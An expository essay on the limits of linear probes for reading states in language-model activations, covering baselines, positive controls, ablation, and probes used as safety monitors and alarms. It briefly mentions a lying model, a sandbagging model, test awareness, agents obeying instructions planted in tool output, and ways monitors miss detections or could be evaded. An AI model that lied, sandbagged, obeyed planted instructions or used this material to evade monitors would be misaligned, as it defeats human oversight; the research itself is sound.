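Suppose one number in a model's activations is +1 if the model believes a statement and −1 if it doesn't, and another is +1 if the model asserts the statement and −1 if it denies it. A lie is a mismatch between the two, a pattern known as XOR ("exclusive or"). All four combinations are equally common:

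| Belief, *x*₁ | Assertion, *x*₂ | Label | Product *x*₁*x*₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | honest | +1 |
| −1 | −1 | honest | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | lie | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | lie | −1 |

The two numbers determine the label, and a probe that multiplies them makes no mistakes. A linear probe gives each case the score *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂. The two lies score *w*₁ − *w*₂ and its negative, and the two honest cases score *w*₁ + *w*₂ and its negative. Whatever the weights, a lie outscores an honest case in exactly half of the pairs, counting each tie as half a win, so the AUROC is 0.5.

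*LEACE* (2023), a paper on removing concepts from activations, proves in general that no linear predictor can beat a constant on log loss, or on any other convex measure of error, if every class has the same average activation vector. If the averages differ, some linear predictor can always beat the constant. In the example, lies and honest cases both average (0, 0), so the best linear probe under log loss has weights of zero and always outputs 0.5. A linear rule can still do better on accuracy by flagging only "believes but denies", which gets three of the four cases right, but training on log loss would not find that rule.

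The result also depends on which lies are in the data. If the model asserts every statement, belief alone separates lies from honest answers, and a linear probe works perfectly. But that probe would have learned to detect disbelief, so it would misclassify every denial.

Exact cancellation is unlikely in a real model, but one type of probe can miss a state that another finds easily. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (2022) tested representations from which an algorithm had removed gender. Linear classifiers with two output classes could recover little of it, but when the classifiers had four to eight output classes, a second classifier could recover gender almost perfectly from their labels.

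It is debatable whether the model in the XOR example represents lying. It has both ingredients, but may never combine them, in which case the multiplying probe does that work itself. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* rejects the distinction and recommends the best-performing probe available, however complex. Its argument is that any probe gives only a lower bound on the information in the activations:

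$$I(T;H) \ge \mathcal{H}(T) - \text{log loss of the probe}$$

Here *T* is the label, *H* is the activations, and *I* is their mutual information, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. The entropy of the label, 𝓗(*T*), is also the log loss of the best constant prediction. A probe that only matches this constant gives a lower bound of zero on the mutual information, so the activations could still contain any amount of information about the label. Someone who prefers simple probes can accept this, because the dispute over probe complexity is about how to interpret a complex probe's success.

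### Too few examples, or the wrong place

With too few training examples, a probe can do worse than a constant prediction even when the activations contain plenty of information. In *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, Pimentel and Cotterell (2021) trained probes on amounts of data ranging from a single example to a language's whole annotated collection. They measured each probe's improvement in log loss over a reference that uses only the frequency of each label. One task was to identify the grammatical relation between two English words. With little data, probes on BERT and similar models did worse than the reference because they overfitted their many input features. Probes on fastText, an older method that gives each word a single fixed vector, beat the reference from the start. With enough data, probes on ALBERT, a relative of BERT, did better than those on fastText.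 Testing only with little data would therefore have led to the conclusion that the fastText vectors contained more grammatical information.

The location matters as well. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) altered a model's activations directly, so they knew where the state was. Their prompt lists nine numbered sentences. While the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model processes them, the researchers add the same vector to the activations of every word in one sentence, leaving the text unchanged. A linear probe then has to identify that sentence from the activations at the last token of the prompt. Random guessing would be right 11.1% of the time.

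A probe at layer 24 was right 99.1% of the time when a vector four times as long as a typical activation was added at layer 0. When the vector was added at layer 6, the same kind of probe was right 83.1% of the time. A probe on any layer before the vector is added would have to guess, because the vector cannot affect earlier layers. So would a probe on any token before the altered sentence, because the model processes text from left to right. Accuracy also fell with distance in untrained networks with the same architecture, where a stronger vector gave 31.5% accuracy just after the list and 21.5% after another 256 tokens.

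For a natural state such as deception, nobody knows in advance which layer and token to probe, so a failure at one layer supports a claim about that layer only.

### When the model encodes the state in other terms

Othello-GPT is a small language model trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Players take turns to place discs, and a move flips any of the opponent's discs that it traps in a line. Earlier researchers had trained probes to predict the contents of each square from the model's activations, as evidence that the model tracks the board. Garg repeated this on 1,000 games of random legal moves, with a reference that knows who placed each disc and when but never works out the flips:

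| What the probe predicts for each square | Reference without flips | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, white or empty | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| Mine, theirs or empty | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

The scores are accuracies, and always naming the most common content gives 0.46. In the second row, "mine" means a disc that belongs to the player about to move. Taken alone, the linear probe for black and white gives no evidence that the model tracks flips. But the linear probe for mine and theirs, trained on the same model and games, is almost perfect and recovers 92% of the headroom.

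Predicting colour with a linear probe is an XOR problem. A disc is black if it is "mine" and black is about to move, or "theirs" and white is about to move. If the activations encode "mine" as a direction, that direction means black on one move and white on the next, and a linear probe cannot reverse it each time. The probe can still identify empty squares, which probably accounts for much of its 0.74 score.

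A more careful comparison would not have prevented the mistake. When Garg used only linear methods for both the reference and the probe, the reference scored 0.76 and the colour probe still scored lower. The colour probe also failed an added-value test, because adding the activations to the reference's features changed accuracy by −0.001. With the labels "mine" and "theirs", adding the activations raised accuracy by 0.18. Better labels helped more than a more flexible probe did. The nonlinear probe for colour recovered 45% of the headroom, which is probably an underestimate because Garg trained it on fewer positions than the original researchers had used.

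The failure still shows, more narrowly, that no single direction in those activations separates black from white throughout a game. The model's behaviour gave reason to doubt any broader conclusion, because its predicted next move was legal in 99.94% of positions, and which moves are legal depends on the flips.

### When the data leave no room

A probe can also fail because no predictor could have done better than the reference. Garg proves that headroom, the gap between what the simple inputs predict and what the full input can predict, vanishes for either of two reasons. Let *O* be the simple inputs, *X* the rest of the input, and *Z* a hidden variable that the model would have to infer from *X*. The target *T* depends on *O* and *Z*. Then the headroom Δ satisfies both

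$$\Delta \le \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[L(O)^2\,\operatorname{Var}(Z\mid O)\big]}{\operatorname{Var}(T)} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \Delta \le \frac{M^2\, I(X;Z\mid O)}{2\operatorname{Var}(T)}$$

*L*(*O*) is the fastest rate at which the target can change with the hidden variable, and *M* is the most it can change in total. The first bound is small when the target hardly depends on the hidden variable, so the floor rises to the ceiling. The second is small when the rest of the input contains little information about the hidden variable, so the ceiling falls to the floor.

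A probe for test awareness, where the hidden variable is whether the sender is a tester, may be unable to beat the reference for two reasons. If every test has lettered answer options and no real request does, layout alone predicts the label perfectly, so the floor equals the ceiling. If testers imitate real users so well that nothing in the prompt distinguishes them, the ceiling falls to chance, and neither the probe nor any model could identify the tests better than chance.

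Garg demonstrated the effect on small transformers trained to do meta-analysis, which combines several studies' estimates of the same effect. Each study has a known sampling variance σ², but the true effect also varies between studies by an unknown amount τ², the heterogeneity. The right weight for a study is 1/(σ² + τ²). The transformer receives each study's estimate and sampling variance and must infer the heterogeneity from how widely the estimates scatter. Garg probed for the heterogeneity and for the logarithm of the summed weights. The floor uses the sampling variances alone, and the ceiling uses the whole input. Garg generated the data and so could calculate both exactly.

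Garg then shifted the data so that sampling error made up a median of 71% of a study's variance instead of 31%. For the largest model:

| | Log of summed weights, before | After | Heterogeneity, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe's *R*² | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.34 |
| Floor | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Ceiling | 0.82 | 0.47 | 0.76 | 0.40 |
| Share of headroom recovered | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

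The share of headroom recovered did not fall, even though the probe's scores fell sharply and the model's own prediction error rose twelvefold. Together, those two changes would normally suggest that the representation had deteriorated. The share held up because the noisier studies contained less information about the heterogeneity, which lowered the ceiling and accounted for most of the lost headroom, while the floor rose only slightly. An added-value test would also have been misleading, since with linear probes the gain from adding activations to the sampling variances fell from 0.58 to 0.31 for the summed weights.

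The model may still have made worse use of what it represented. Its error was 3% above an ideal estimator's before the shift and about twice as large afterwards. Some of this gap was unavoidable because the ideal estimator is given the true heterogeneity, which the shifted data hide. Garg did not calculate the lowest error achievable from the data, so the size of the unavoidable part is unknown.

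In this experiment, the probe's score stayed above the reference's. If the noise had grown further, even a probe that recovered all the available information would eventually have only tied with the reference.

### The data-processing argument

When a language model with fixed weights processes a text, the text determines its activations. According to the data-processing inequality, a standard result in information theory, computing on data cannot add information about anything else. If *X* is the full input, then

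$$I(T;H) \le I(T;X)$$

A reader with unlimited knowledge and computing power could therefore predict any label from the text at least as well as the best probe could from the activations. When researchers report that activations contain something "beyond the text", they can only mean something that a limited reader, such as a word-based classifier or an 8-billion-parameter model, doesn't get from the text.

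This argument holds only if the reader has the whole input, and the monitors in Hollinsworth and colleagues' sabotage tests did not have it. The argument also fails when the input is only partly known, as when Garg probed recordings from an animal's brain. Brain activity may reflect sensations that nobody measured, so the measured inputs set no upper limit on the probe's score.

Activations also lose almost no information about the input. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* notes that the two sides of the inequality are equal if no two inputs produce the same activations, and assumes that none do. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved this for standard transformers in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*. If the initial weights are random and training takes a finite number of ordinary gradient steps, then with probability 1 any two different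 prompts give different activations at the last token. They compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts in each of several models and found no pair with the same activations. They also wrote an algorithm that recovers the prompt from the activations at every position. It tries possible next tokens until one reproduces the observed activations, then moves to the next position. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, it recovered every token from GPT-2's activations, taking 28 seconds per prompt on average.

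Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that if probes fail, "it is not because the information is missing". This is right about information in the input, but it doesn't help much to determine what a model represents. Their proof covers randomly initialised networks as well as trained ones, so an untrained network also retains everything in a prompt that could indicate a test, though nobody would say that it recognises tests. In this sense of "information", a failed probe could never show that information is absent, and a successful probe would show almost nothing about the model.

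The differences between activations can also be tiny. In the first layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the activations for the two closest prompts were 0.001 apart. That difference is enough in principle to distinguish the prompts, but a probe trained on a few hundred examples could hardly use it. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026), a follow-up study, likewise describes the difficulty as computing the input efficiently from activations that already determine it.

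### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define a kind of information that depends on who is reading. They first choose a family 𝒱 of predictors, such as all linear probes. The usable information that activations *H* provide about a label *T* is then

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(H \to T) = \underbrace{\min_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[\varnothing](T)\big]}_{\text{best constant}} - \underbrace{\min_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[H](T)\big]}_{\text{best probe in the family}}$$

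where *f*[*H*](*T*) is the probability that the predictor gives to the true label and ∅ means that it receives no input. The first term is the log loss of a constant set to the base rate, so usable information is a probe's gain over a fixed reference. If the family contains every possible predictor, the definition becomes ordinary mutual information.

In the XOR example, the label has one bit of entropy. A linear probe can use none of it, while a probe that multiplies the two numbers can use all of it. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) states the general rule that a representation which encodes a label in a highly nonlinear form can have high total information but little usable information.

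Unlike mutual information, usable information can increase through computation, such as decrypting a message. *Data Checklist* (2024) makes the same point about features a model computes from text.

A failed probe shows only that predictors of its type, trained on this much data, could not extract more than the reference did. Using a larger family of predictors only partly solves this. Xu and colleagues prove an upper bound on the error in estimating usable information from a sample. For most families, halving this bound takes about four times as many examples, and the bound is larger for more complex families. A probe may therefore miss the state because it is too simple to express the right rule or too complex to learn it from the available data.

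Failing to beat the reference would mean more if the family of predictors were sufficiently powerful. *LEACE* argues that if no predictor in a family can beat a constant, and the family is expressive enough compared with the model, then the model cannot use the concept either. The family should be compared with the layers after the probed one, because the model uses those layers to read the activations. A linear probe is far weaker than dozens of further layers, so its failure does not show that the model cannot use the state.

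### Labels that depend on the model's weights

A label such as harm depends only on the text *X*, but labels for correctness and lying also depend on what the model learned in training, which is stored in its weights θ. These labels, like the activations, are therefore functions of both *X* and θ.

If all the cases come from one model, the weights θ are fixed and the data-processing argument still applies. Apart from randomness in sampling, the text determines whether the model will answer correctly, but a reader needs the weights, or many labelled examples of this model's behaviour, to work that out. Garg describes a probe's advantage over a text reference in this setting as what the model adds through knowledge from its training or computation.

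If the cases come from several models, the same text can have different labels, and the activations can reduce uncertainty that no reader of the text could. The limit is how much the weights themselves reveal about the label:

$$I(T;H \mid X) \le I(T;\theta \mid X)$$

Hollinsworth and colleagues compared a lying model with an honest one that gave the same denials, so the probe's information was literally not in the text.

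A tie with an observer means different things for harmfulness and correctness labels. A capable observer can judge harmfulness for itself, so we would expect a tie even if the model represents harm perfectly. For correctness, a tie is more informative on questions where the two models disagree, because the observer can no longer rely on the same questions being hard for both models. A probe that can't beat the observer on these questions has probably found nothing specific to its own model.

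### What would support absence

The best protection against a false conclusion is a positive control, in which researchers plant a state and check that the same procedure finds it. Rubin and colleagues' altered activations can serve as one. The researchers know the right answer in every trial, and the text stays the same whichever sentence's activations they alter, so a text reference can't do better than chance. At one setting, the real probe was 83.1% accurate, while a probe trained on shuffled labels was 12.0% accurate, close to chance.

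A positive control should also include weak signals, to find out how faint a state the probe can detect. Rubin and colleagues did this in untrained networks, without telling the network that anything might change:

| Length of the added vector, relative to a typical activation | Accuracy just after the list | Accuracy 256 tokens later |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 11.5% | 10.9% |
| 1 | 12.2% | 11.5% |
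| 2 | 16.9% | 13.5% |
| 4 | 27.4% | 19.1% |
| 8 | 31.5% | 21.5% |

When the researchers added a vector of length 1, which is as long as a typical activation, to every word of the sentence, the probe did no measurably better than with no vector. Each figure comes from 540 trials, and any difference was within the margin of error of nearly three percentage points. If a natural state left a trace this faint, the same probe would miss it.

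The results for the pretrained model show why the control without a planted state also matters. When nothing had been added, the probe was right 14.1% to 14.3% of the time, significantly above the 11.1% expected by chance, and Rubin and colleagues could not find the cause. With the longest vector, accuracy 256 tokens after the list was also 14.3%, which looks like a weak signal when compared with chance but fails to beat the measured control. The untrained networks succeeded at the same distance, but the researchers do not conclude that pretraining erases the trace, because they cannot explain the control.

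A probe that detects a planted vector may still miss deception, which may look nothing like a large artificial disturbance. Training a model to have a hidden behaviour gives a more realistic control, but it is less certain that the model has the intended state, as with Hollinsworth and colleagues' sandbagging model. Asking the model cannot replace using a probe. In an early version of OLMo 3, after 8.4 billion tokens of training, the probe identified the altered sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were at chance.

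The evidence that the model doesn't represent the state is stronger if several types of probe fail, across many layers and tokens and with more than one way of labelling the state, as Othello shows. The reference or null then has to go through the same search.

The data must separate the state from the wording without removing every cue. To test whether Llama-2-Chat represents a user's age, for example, researchers would need conversations that don't state the age or make it obvious, but that contain indirect evidence a capable model could use but a word-based classifier would miss. If they removed every hint, the model could not infer the age, and the best possible accuracy would fall to chance.

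Rubin and colleagues warn that their probes' failure on new sentences without numbering does not establish that the activations contain no recoverable information. They trained the probes on numbered lists in the untrained networks, then applied them to new sentences without retraining. The probes were right 20.6% to 28.9% of the time when the sentences were numbered, but only 11.1% to 12.2% of the time, which is chance, when the numbering was removed. The researchers had planted the state in both cases. Removing the numbering also shortened the text and moved the sentences closer to the probe, so it is unclear which change mattered. Retraining a probe on unnumbered lists would help to distinguish a missing signal from one that had only changed form. The same applies to the harm probes that failed on unfamiliar collections of requests.

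Ashuach and colleagues' null result on mathematics meets several of these conditions, since the same method found a small advantage on factual questions. It is fairly good evidence that the probed activations contained little usable information specific to the model. But the probes used activations from before the model had written anything, so they would have missed any information about its own success that emerges only as it works through the problem.

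## Is beating the reference enough, and is it always necessary?

Beating a reference isn't enough to show that a detector reads the intended state, because the probe may use a cue that the reference missed or read a related state instead. Even if the probe reads the right state, the model may not use that state. A probe also doesn't always have to beat a reference to be worth running. One that only ties with a language-model monitor can take over most of the monitor's work with a tiny fraction of the compute.

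### A high score for a related state

Devbunova's probe for test awareness easily beats a constant baseline, but it mostly detects the layout of benchmark questions. Comparing the probe with a rule based on layout reveals this error. The error is harder to notice when a probe detects a real model state that is similar to the intended one.

A model that reasons in writing often names several candidates before choosing one. Suppose it is about to write "Bob", but will later reject Bob and answer "Alice". A probe for the model's answer, applied at the token just before "Bob", might pick up either name. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) trained two probes at such tokens, one for the next candidate mentioned and one for the final answer. They used synthetic puzzles and analysed only runs that named a wrong candidate first and ended in the right answer.

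The reference for the final answer is a random guess among all the candidates. The next candidate is always wrong at these positions, so its reference is a random guess among only the wrong candidates, which is slightly harder to beat.

| Model | Next candidate: probe | Next candidate: guess | Final answer: probe | Final answer: guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 96.6% | 23.4% | 22.1% | 18.6% |
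| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.7% | 24.4% | 24.0% | 19.2% |

The same confusion could inflate an ordinary evaluation, because the next candidate and the final answer are the same in the conclusion of the reasoning. In that part, the final-answer probe on Qwen3.5-4B was right 18.2% of the time sixteen tokens before the answer, 39.3% four tokens before and 85.7% one token before. The last figure is far above what any constant guess would score, but a probe that detected only the next word could also reach it.

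As a positive control, Han and colleagues added the correct candidate's vector to the activations before the wrong candidates. This raised accuracy on Qwen3.5-4B from 22.1% to 31.7% at a tenth of full strength, and to 24.9% at a thirtieth. If the model represents its final answer in this form at these positions, the signal is very weak. The model could still represent the answer in another form.

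The order reversed when Qwen3-8B reasoned about multiple-choice questions from MMLU and the probes read all the reasoning so far. The probe for the final answer beat always predicting the most common letter by 62.8 percentage points, and the probe for the next letter mentioned beat it by 23.0. The final-answer probe led its reference by 40.2 points even before the model had mentioned any option. On the 102 questions that the model got wrong, this probe predicted the model's answer 79.8% of the time and the correct answer 11.5%, so it was not simply detecting the right option.

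The model, task, positions and probe type all differ between the two experiments. Han and colleagues tried a matched comparison, but the next-mention probes did not train reliably on the original puzzles, so nobody knows which difference reverses the order. Anyone who claims that a probe reads a settled answer should therefore also train a next-mention probe at the same positions.

### A reference built from values in the prompt

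A reference can also fail to account for something as simple as which words appear in the prompt. In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) gave 16 models a list of eight pairs, each joining a noun to an action word. After 64 random tokens, they asked which action went with one of the nouns. The action words came from a pool of 25, so a random guess from the pool is right 4% of the time. But a guess from the eight action words in the prompt is right 12.5% of the time. A probe could therefore score about three times the pool's chance level without any information about the pairing.

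Ravulapalli and colleagues used the 12.5% as their reference. On questions that the models answered wrongly, the probes beat it by an average of 19.6 points (interval 10.1 to 29.6) across the 14 models with enough errors. An even stricter reference would exclude the model's own wrong answer. If that answer was one of the eight, guessing among the other seven would be right 14.3% of the time, which would hardly change the result.

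They also kept the list fixed and asked about each of the eight nouns in turn. A probe that detects only which words are present, or which came last, would give the same answer each time and score exactly 12.5%. The actual probes beat this by 37.1 points on average.

The choice of reference changed the conclusion when the target was the result of a computation. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) probed four models for the final value of a variable in a program. A random guess among all possible values would be right 10% of the time, and on three of the models the probe scored 2.8 to 3.7 times that. But a random guess among the values in the prompt would be right about 31% of the time. The probes scored 0.9 to 1.2 times this second reference, and the interval for each of the four models included it.

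### Does the model use what the probe finds?

When a probe finds the right action word and the model names the wrong one, the information may still have reached the model's output scores. Ravulapalli and Chadha give an example. Suppose the right answer is A or B with equal probability. The model always gives A a score of 0, and gives B a score of −1 when B is right and −2 when A is right, so it always answers A. A probe on the activations could be right whenever the model is wrong, but so could anyone who reads B's score. In this example, only the step of picking the highest score discards the information.

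The appropriate reference here is a classifier fitted to the model's output scores. Ravulapalli and Chadha compared this reference with a classifier fitted to the final activations, on the errors of the fully trained Pythia-1.4B. The activation classifier did no better, with a difference in log loss of −0.007 (interval −0.179 to 0.162). They had only 20 training examples per action word, so the test could have missed a real advantage.

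To learn whether a state affects behaviour, researchers have to change the state and measure the output. *Represented but Ignored* (2026) does this in two ways to test whether intonation affects the answers of models that process speech. Direction injection adds a vector that points from the average activation for one kind of intonation to the average for another. Activation patching copies in activations that the model computed for an input with the opposite intonation. Both methods moved the answer probabilities in the predicted direction. Patching is a useful second test because an injected vector may produce activations that never occur naturally.

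In a patching experiment on their puzzles, Han and colleagues replaced the activations just before the model named one candidate with those from just before it named another. The model then named the other candidate 70.0% of the time, compared with 8.6% when the inserted activations came from a random position in the same run. The final answer changed in 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% without patching. They treat this experiment as exploratory, and activations just before a word are almost certain to affect that word. Still, the result fits the view that these activations represent the next candidate rather than the final answer.

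For the noun and action pairs, whenever the model and the probe picked different words, Ravulapalli and colleagues shifted the activations away from the model's word and towards the probe's. Accuracy rose on all eight models they tested, by 16.8 points on average (interval 6.6 to 28.0), and random directions of the same length corrected fewer errors. The information the probe finds can therefore improve the answer. The result does not show that an unmodified model uses the same direction, because the researchers made the shift.

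### Why the probe needs refitting after a removal

The opposite kind of test removes the state. If *w* is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, researchers replace the activations *h* with

$$h' = h - (h \cdot w)\,w$$

and measure how much worse the model performs. They often take a large drop as evidence that the model needs the state, and no drop as evidence that it doesn't. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, shows that neither conclusion follows, because the state may still be there.

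Suppose a layer stores a yes-or-no label *y* twice, so its activations are (*y*, *y*), and the probe reads the first number. Removing the probe's direction leaves (0, *y*). The old probe fails, but a new probe can read the label perfectly from the second number. The model's performance collapses if the later layers use the first number, but doesn't change if they use the second. The activations still contain the label in both cases, so the test doesn't measure how the model performs without it.

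Jiang checked this on small networks of five types, trained on three tasks. After Jiang removed one direction, a refitted probe was within 0.02 of its original accuracy in 58 of 60 runs. On the task of counting open brackets, the networks still lost close to a third of their accuracy. On the other two tasks, which require tracking parity and the order of shuffled items, they lost at most 4.9%, which would normally suggest that they did not need the state.

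A better test is to remove a direction, refit the probe, and repeat until no linear probe beats chance or the number of directions reaches a limit. Jiang then deleted all the collected directions at once. On the parity and ordering tasks, this eliminated 78% to 98% of the network's lead over chance in nine of ten combinations of network and task. Deleting the same number of random directions eliminated at most 4%. The networks depended on these parts of their activations, even though removing a single direction had suggested otherwise.

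This procedure has limits too. On the bracket task, it removed 100 of the 128 available directions without bringing the probe to chance, and deleting 100 random directions also did heavy damage. With larger pretrained models, the probe reached chance in only 4 of 16 runs. A state could also survive in a form that no linear probe can read. In one run on the parity task, the probe fell to chance after 23 removals, yet the network performed as well as before. That run is better evidence than a single removal could give that the state was decodable but unnecessary.

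*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) reports a probe whose predictions correlated at about 0.67 with the depth of nested brackets, but removing the directions the probe identified caused no drop in performance on the harder tests. The paper concludes that the model encodes depth without using it for prediction. By Jiang's argument, that conclusion holds only if a refitted probe also fails after the removal. Other interventions in the paper suggest that the model's attention mechanism reads related directions.

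### Useful without private information

Someone who runs a monitor may object that the monitor can be useful without any information beyond the text. If the text determines the label, the data-processing argument shows that no probe could add information about the label anyway. A smoke alarm is useful even if a person in the room could smell the smoke, because it saves someone from having to keep watch all night.

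The objection is right about one claim but not about the other, and each claim needs more than the right reference:

| Claim | What the detector should beat | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| It is a useful alarm | Any other monitor one could run at the same cost, compared at the same false-alarm rate | A threshold set in advance and tested on new cases |
| It reads an internal state | A text reference or observer, and probes for related states at the same positions | An intervention, if the claim is that the model uses the state |

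A probe that only ties with another monitor in accuracy can still be the better detector, because it adds so little compute. But this argument works only against monitors that take a lot of compute to run. A word-count classifier takes almost none, so a probe that ties with one needs some other advantage, such as the better transfer to new wording that Schwarz found.

Kramár and colleagues scored their cyberattack probes and the prompted Gemini models by a weighted error, in which a false alarm on an ordinary prompt counts ten times as much as a missed attack.

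| Classifier | Weighted error | False alarms on ordinary prompts | Attacks missed in short prompts | Attacks missed in very long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.04% | 0.3% | 8.6% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.21% | 0.2% | 16.0% | 13.4% |
| Selected probe | 2.64% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 3.71% | 0.7% | 11.4% | 55.4% |
| Simple linear probe | 6.18% | 1.1% | 13.7% | 99.1% |

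The selected probe costs over 10,000 times less to run than the language models. With the simple probe, a long prompt dilutes a short harmful request. The selected probe prevents this by averaging over windows of ten tokens and taking the highest result. Its main weakness was attacks disguised as stories. It missed 42.5% of these, while Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 20.7%. Kramár and colleagues also combined the two, sending Flash only the 8% of requests for which the probe's scores were least conclusive. This gave a lower error than either alone, although the error bars are wide.

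*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic, found a similar trade-off when detecting requests about biological weapons. It compared probes with separate classifiers of several sizes. Among probes that add almost no compute, the best performed between a classifier that uses 2% as much compute as the protected model and one that uses 9%. The paper puts that probe's own compute at about 0.1%, an illustrative figure because the real one is confidential. A probe that averaged over the whole prompt did worse than even the smallest classifier, which uses 0.6%. The test attackers had targeted other classifiers, so the probes might do worse against someone trying to evade them.

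A later Anthropic system uses such a probe in a full monitoring pipeline. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 nearly matched a classifier built from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The probe's scores were also less correlated with that classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores were with each other, and combining the probe with the classifier worked better than using either alone.

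In a trial on real traffic, the probe screened every exchange and passed about 5.5% to the classifier. The system flagged 0.05% of traffic and cost about 40 times less than running an earlier classifier on everything. Only part of that saving came from the probe, because a two-stage system without one had already cut the cost by a factor of 5.4, partly through newer models and more efficient software. The version with the probe cut it by roughly another factor of 8.

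Guan, Chen and Pan (2026), in *When Do Model Internals Help?*, compared probes and text monitors on the same responses by Qwen2.5-32B. The best text monitor had an AUROC of 0.996 and the best probe 0.982. The text monitor needed about 760,000 times as much extra computation as one of the probes, whose AUROC was 0.971. The probe loses this advantage if a model has to process the text again to produce the activations.

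### Why a good score is not yet a valid alarm

An alarm needs a threshold, and AUROC does not measure how well a particular threshold works. In the same comparison, Guan and colleagues set thresholds on separate data to give a 5% false alarm rate. On the test data, the probe with the highest AUROC caught 98.6% of harmful responses but flagged 19.0% of safe ones. The text monitor caught 96.8% of harmful responses and flagged 5.6% of safe ones.

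*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) found a larger gap between ranking and detection. It used AgentDojo, a set of tasks in which an agent reads tool output containing a planted instruction. A probe had to predict, before the agent's next action, whether the agent would carry out the instruction. One version of the probe had an AUROC of 0.922 over individual attempts, but at a threshold meant to limit false alarms to 5%, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the instruction at least once. A text reference caught two. With a limit of 10%, the text reference caught 22, but its threshold did not keep false alarms within that limit on the new data, where it raised them on 20% of safe cases.

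Part of the gap comes from the unit of counting. The AUROC treats each attempt separately, whereas Gao counted alarms per case, with up to ten attempts at each. If a safe case offers *n* independent chances of a false alarm, each with probability *q*, the chance of at least one is

$$1 - (1-q)^n$$

If a detector has a 5% false positive rate on each of ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one false positive is about 40%. Limiting false positives to 5% per case therefore requires a much stricter threshold for each attempt, and a detector with a high AUROC may catch very little at that threshold.

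The number of calibration cases also matters. To establish a 5% limit on the false-alarm rate with 95% confidence, Gao's method needs at least 59 independent safe cases, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. On a second set of agent tasks, a probe had an AUROC of 0.874, but only 23 such cases were available, fewer than the 29 needed even for a 10% limit. The method therefore set no threshold and raised no alarms, so reporting a false-alarm rate of zero would be misleading.

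Gao requires different evidence for different claims. Good ranking on new cases shows that the activations contain something predictive. A gain over a capable text reference shows that the probe adds predictive value to that reference. A valid alarm also needs a threshold fixed beforehand, enough test cases, and acceptable rates of detection and false alarms on new data. None of the four datasets Gao examined met this standard, which included catching at least 80% of positive cases, a minimum Gao chose for the study.

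A small gain in AUROC can also accompany a large gain in detection. On McKenzie and colleagues' high-stakes conversations, adding activations to a word-based classifier raised its AUROC only from 0.940 to 0.957. But at the threshold meant to give 5% false alarms, it raised the share of high-stakes conversations detected from 37.8% to 64.2%. Both classifiers had actual false-alarm rates below 1%.

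The most direct way to test whether a probe is useful is to act on its alarms. Guan and colleagues took a 14-billion-parameter model that had lost much of its safety training during later fine-tuning, and replaced every response that a probe flagged with a refusal. The attack success rate fell from 50.0% to 4.2%, while refusals of harmless requests rose from 10.8% to 12.4%. The probe read the activations of a different, larger model as it processed the finished responses, and had no access to the protected model's internal states. The probe was still useful, but it lacked the usual advantage of needing little extra compute, because the larger model had to read every response.
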